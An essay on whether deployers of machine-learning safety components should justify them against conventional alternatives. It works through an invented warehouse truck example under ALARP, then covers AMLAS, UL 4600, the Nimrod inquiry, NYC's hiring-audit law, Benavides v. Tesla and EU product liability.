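*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff from the Health and Safety Executive, gives an example of such a comparison. It compares three ways of checking X-ray images of welds: a human inspector, a neural network, and a hybrid in which the inspector re-examines any image where the network predicts one of the two more serious defects. For a sound weld, the hybrid costs about £44 and the inspector £350. For a defective weld, the inspector is cheaper on average, because a defect that the network misses can lead to an expensive failure. If the three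 types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is the better choice only when at least 84.5% of the welds are sound. The record should include that percentage, because if a contractor's workmanship got worse, the inspector could become the better choice even though the network hadn't changed.

Di Francesco and colleagues also allow for the limits of a small test. Their network recognised all 60 test welds that had one serious defect, lack of penetration. Because 60 successes can't rule out a future mistake, their calculation still gives the network a 1 in 64 chance of passing the next such weld as sound. With an average failure cost of £97,500, this adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld with that defect. The calculation assumes, however, that the inspector never makes a mistake. They admit that this is unrealistic and chose it to give the network the hardest possible competitor.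 Because they state the assumption, a reader who disagrees can change it and redo the calculation.

### A record for the truck

The warehouse's record could fit on a page. The figures are invented, as before.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Stop for anyone in the truck's path, with at most five dangerous misses per million encounters |
| Why not the scanner alone | It is the safest option, with one miss a year, but would give up £400,000 a year to avert £60,000 of harm. That is a ratio of 6.7, and our limit is 3 |
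| Why not the camera alone | It would gain another £200,000 a year but add £510,000 of harm |
| Why not a separate walkway | There is no room for one in the picking aisles |
| Risk added | Two more misses a year than with the scanner, or about one more injury every five years, to warehouse staff |
| Evidence | The supplier's test of option C at other sites: three misses in one million encounters, network version 4.2 |
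| Uncertainty | The true rate could be between 0.6 and 8.8 misses per million. Nobody has tested the system with wheelchair users |
| Decision | Add the camera but keep the scanner's stop zones at full size. Reduce them only after a test with wheelchair users and five million logged encounters, with no more than 15 in which the smaller zones would have been too short |
| Reopen the choice if | The supplier changes the network, a better scanner goes on sale, the lighting, layout or workwear changes, a truck misses someone, or two years pass |
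| Signed | The operations director, who accepts the risk, and a safety engineer who checked the figures and had no part in choosing the camera |

Writing down the uncertainty changes the decision. At the best estimate of three misses per million, option C passes ALARP with a factor of 3. Above about 5.4, it fails and the warehouse has to use the scanner alone. The supplier's test can't rule out a rate that high, so the warehouse can't yet justify the smaller stop zones.

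Keeping the zones at full size protects people in the meantime. The truck can log each encounter in which a smaller zone would have been too short, giving the warehouse the missing evidence. This warehouse would need five years to record five million encounters. A supplier with 20 similar customers could record them in three months, though the warehouse would again have to argue that those sites resemble its own.

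### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

Developers writing a safety case can draw on AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning components, and UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles. Neither requires them to justify choosing a learned component.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* starts after the developer has chosen to use a learned component. Its inputs include a description of that component and the safety requirements for the whole system. The developer then builds the safety argument in six stages, from scoping to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

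AMLAS includes a claim that the type of model suits the requirements, which is the closest it comes to a comparison. A developer could support that claim by explaining why it used a deep network instead of a decision tree, without ever mentioning a scanner. AMLAS does allow developers to use a backup without machine learning to reduce what they must prove about the learned component, which gives the truck's supplier a reason to keep the scanner. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for dealing mainly with development, so a deployer would have to do more work on the conditions for reopening the choice.

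UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. According to UL (2023), the development team must consider a long list of prompts, such as faulty sensors and crowds in the road, and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. If the team excludes a situation, it has to argue that the exclusion is safe. A vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow, for example, still needs an argument about what it will do if it snows unexpectedly during a journey. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the standard also requires evidence for a claim about how well the vehicle perceives its surroundings, including, at a minimum, the rates at which it misses real objects and detects ones that aren't there.

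However, UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as technology neutral, and deciding what level of risk society should accept is outside the standard's scope. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes the safety case must define what "safe" means. A team could therefore set a target that a camera alone would meet, and argue for it thoroughly, without comparing the camera to anything else.

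The rule about exclusions would be a good model for a duty to justify. A deployer could reject the scanner but would then have to argue that the result is still acceptable.

Even a safety case that addresses whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) may compare only learned components. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) bases an ALARP claim on considering every design measure that could improve the machine learning's safety performance. In its study for the nuclear regulator, Adelard also considers conventional systems. It warns that an operator may find it hard to show that using AI keeps risk ALARP if engineers can show that a conventional system does the job adequately and reliably.

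### How records go wrong

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees at over £3 million. *The Nimrod Review* called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave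 Review*) and concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Someone who already believes a system is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. Camera suppliers make a similar argument when they point to thousands of cameras already in use. One remedy is to pay somebody to try to make the truck fail to detect a person, then record everything they tried, including the attempts that succeeded.

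A deployer can also choose alternatives that are bound to lose. Suppose the camera's supplier runs the comparison and always sets the scanner's stop zones for the heaviest load, so lightly loaded trucks keep stopping for no reason. If a properly adjusted scanner would recover £250,000 of the £400,000 difference, choosing it over option C would give up only £150,000 to avert £60,000 of harm, a ratio of 2.5. Under a factor of 3, the warehouse would have to use the scanner. The warehouse could avoid such an unfair comparison by having the scanner's own supplier adjust it.

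Deployers sometimes write the analysis after they have made the decision. If the warehouse signed the purchase contract in March and dated the comparison June, the comparison can't have influenced the purchase. The warehouse may not be acting dishonestly, since people easily find good reasons for something they have already bought. A rule-maker could require deployers to write a dated first version of the comparison before they sign the contract.

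Other organisations produce no record, or none that anyone can find. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders can't check those decisions. A duty to justify would have the same problem if deployers could decide privately that their component wasn't safety-relevant, so they should at least have to record that decision.

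Enforcement of the law was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Who can check

An internal reviewer can see nearly everything, including drafts and tests that went badly, and intervene before the warehouse buys anything. But the reviewer works for the organisation that wants the camera, and may report to the manager who chose it.

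An independent assessor should be harder to pressure. UL 4600 requires one, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may be an employee of the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the standard concerns the quality of the safety argument and does not test the vehicle. The Nimrod case still missed the main dangers even though an outside organisation had an independent role.

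A regulator with the power to refuse has the most influence before an accident, but it sees mainly what the deployer submits. Di Francesco and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether the deployer has documented how the model's outputs lead to real decisions, and whether it reports performance with its uncertainty instead of a single figure or a few favourable examples. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes between versions. With a registry of warehouse records, a regulator could easily spot identical paragraphs from 50 sites.

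The public usually sees little of a safety case. UL 4600 doesn't require developers to publish any of it, and the standard's assessment report covers how far the developer met the standard but doesn't include the argument. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a 2021 proposal to the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues would instead use such cases to inform the people a system affects. For the truck, those people are the warehouse staff, who may know things the engineers don't, such as which aisle people cut through when they are late for a break. They would learn a lot from a one-page record like the truck's, and it would reveal few trade secrets.

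But staff can't do the whole job, because no worker can measure a miss rate of three in a million. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026) similarly argues that individuals should not have to identify and challenge harmful AI systems used by the British government. It proposes an independent regulator, regular audits, and expiring approvals for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

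A court can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so it may see more than any regulator. But it normally gets involved only after someone has been hurt, and only if someone sues.

### What the buyer of a closed product can know

If the warehouse bought a sealed camera from a supplier that reveals little about it, the warehouse can still measure how often the trucks stop needlessly, stage tests with the clothing its staff wear, and log near misses. But it can't find out which images the developer used for training or how many versions failed before this one passed.

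The supplier may not know everything either. Adelard notes that developers often start from a model someone else has trained, and that these models often lack a clear history of their code or training data. Such a model could contain a backdoor, deliberate or accidental, that makes it misbehave in particular circumstances. Adelard still thinks it can be justified in many applications, especially low-hazard ones, if enough is known about the training data and intended operating conditions to show that they are relevant.

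A third party may also change a model without notice, as Lee and colleagues warn. An overnight update to the truck's model could make the record's evidence about version 4.2 irrelevant before the morning shift.

The warehouse has most of its bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for the full test report, including the failures, and for the right to delay updates until it has seen new test results. If the supplier refuses, the warehouse should enter "unknown" in the record, and a regulator could treat a long list of unknowns as a reason to require full-size stop zones. A small warehouse will have little leverage over a large supplier, so a rule that placed a duty on deployers would probably have to make suppliers provide this information.

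### Liability after an accident

Many American courts already compare designs after an accident. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to propose the alternative, though an expert can describe it without building it.

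A worker hit by a truck with the smaller stop zones could propose full-size zones, which need no new equipment. The supplier would reply that full-size zones slow the work. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer, rather than the injured person, may have to prove whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

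*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how such an argument can work. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and looked down for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot, using the car's location to prevent the system from working on roads it wasn't designed for. A geofence is conventional code that limits the existing system, so they did not need to propose a different neural network. US accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control.

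In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Florida doesn't require plaintiffs to prove that a better design existed, and juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the geofencing argument mattered.

The case also depended on obtaining the evidence. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car. Tesla denied hiding the data.

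The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with this problem more directly. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

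Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive doesn't require a comparison of designs, and it states that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. An injured worker could still use the scanner as evidence of what people can expect from a warehouse truck, but the supplier would not be liable just because the scanner misses fewer people.

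### Whether liability makes a duty redundant

Opponents of a duty to justify learned components in advance can argue that a company facing a $243 million verdict will consider alternatives without having to fill out a form. Under liability alone, the many deployers whose systems never hurt anyone also don't have to write a justification.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when this argument works. Liability is more attractive when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and when it costs less to administer than regulation. It is less attractive when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued.

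The warehouse does know its aisles better than any regulator, and it could probably afford to compensate someone for a crushed foot. An explosion at a chemical plant could cost more than the company is worth, so liability would be a weaker deterrent there. But even the warehouse might never face a lawsuit, because Option C causes about one extra injury every five years, and the injured worker would have to discover that a larger stop zone would have prevented the injury.

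The worker might also have to sue someone other than the employer. In most of the United States, workers' compensation pays for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return employees generally can't sue their employer for negligence, though they can sue the camera's manufacturer. The EU directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, and covers deployers chiefly if they have substantially modified the product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped people sue those who use AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

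Product liability therefore mainly pressures developers, although the deployer sets the truck's speed and, within the supplier's limits, the size of its stop zones. This is the strongest reason to add a prior duty, at least where injured people can't easily sue the deployer. The reason is weaker in Britain, where employees can sue a negligent employer and health and safety law already requires employers to reduce risks.

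The two can also work against each other. If a warehouse writes "the scanner would miss fewer people, but it would cost us £400,000 a year", an injured worker's lawyer can use that sentence as strong evidence against it. Its own lawyers may therefore advise it to write something vaguer. The EU's presumption of a defect penalises manufacturers that withhold evidence, but it doesn't address records that were vague from the start. A rule-maker could reduce the incentive to be vague by letting a complete record, dated before the purchase, count in the deployer's favour in court, and by treating a missing or empty one as evidence of negligence.
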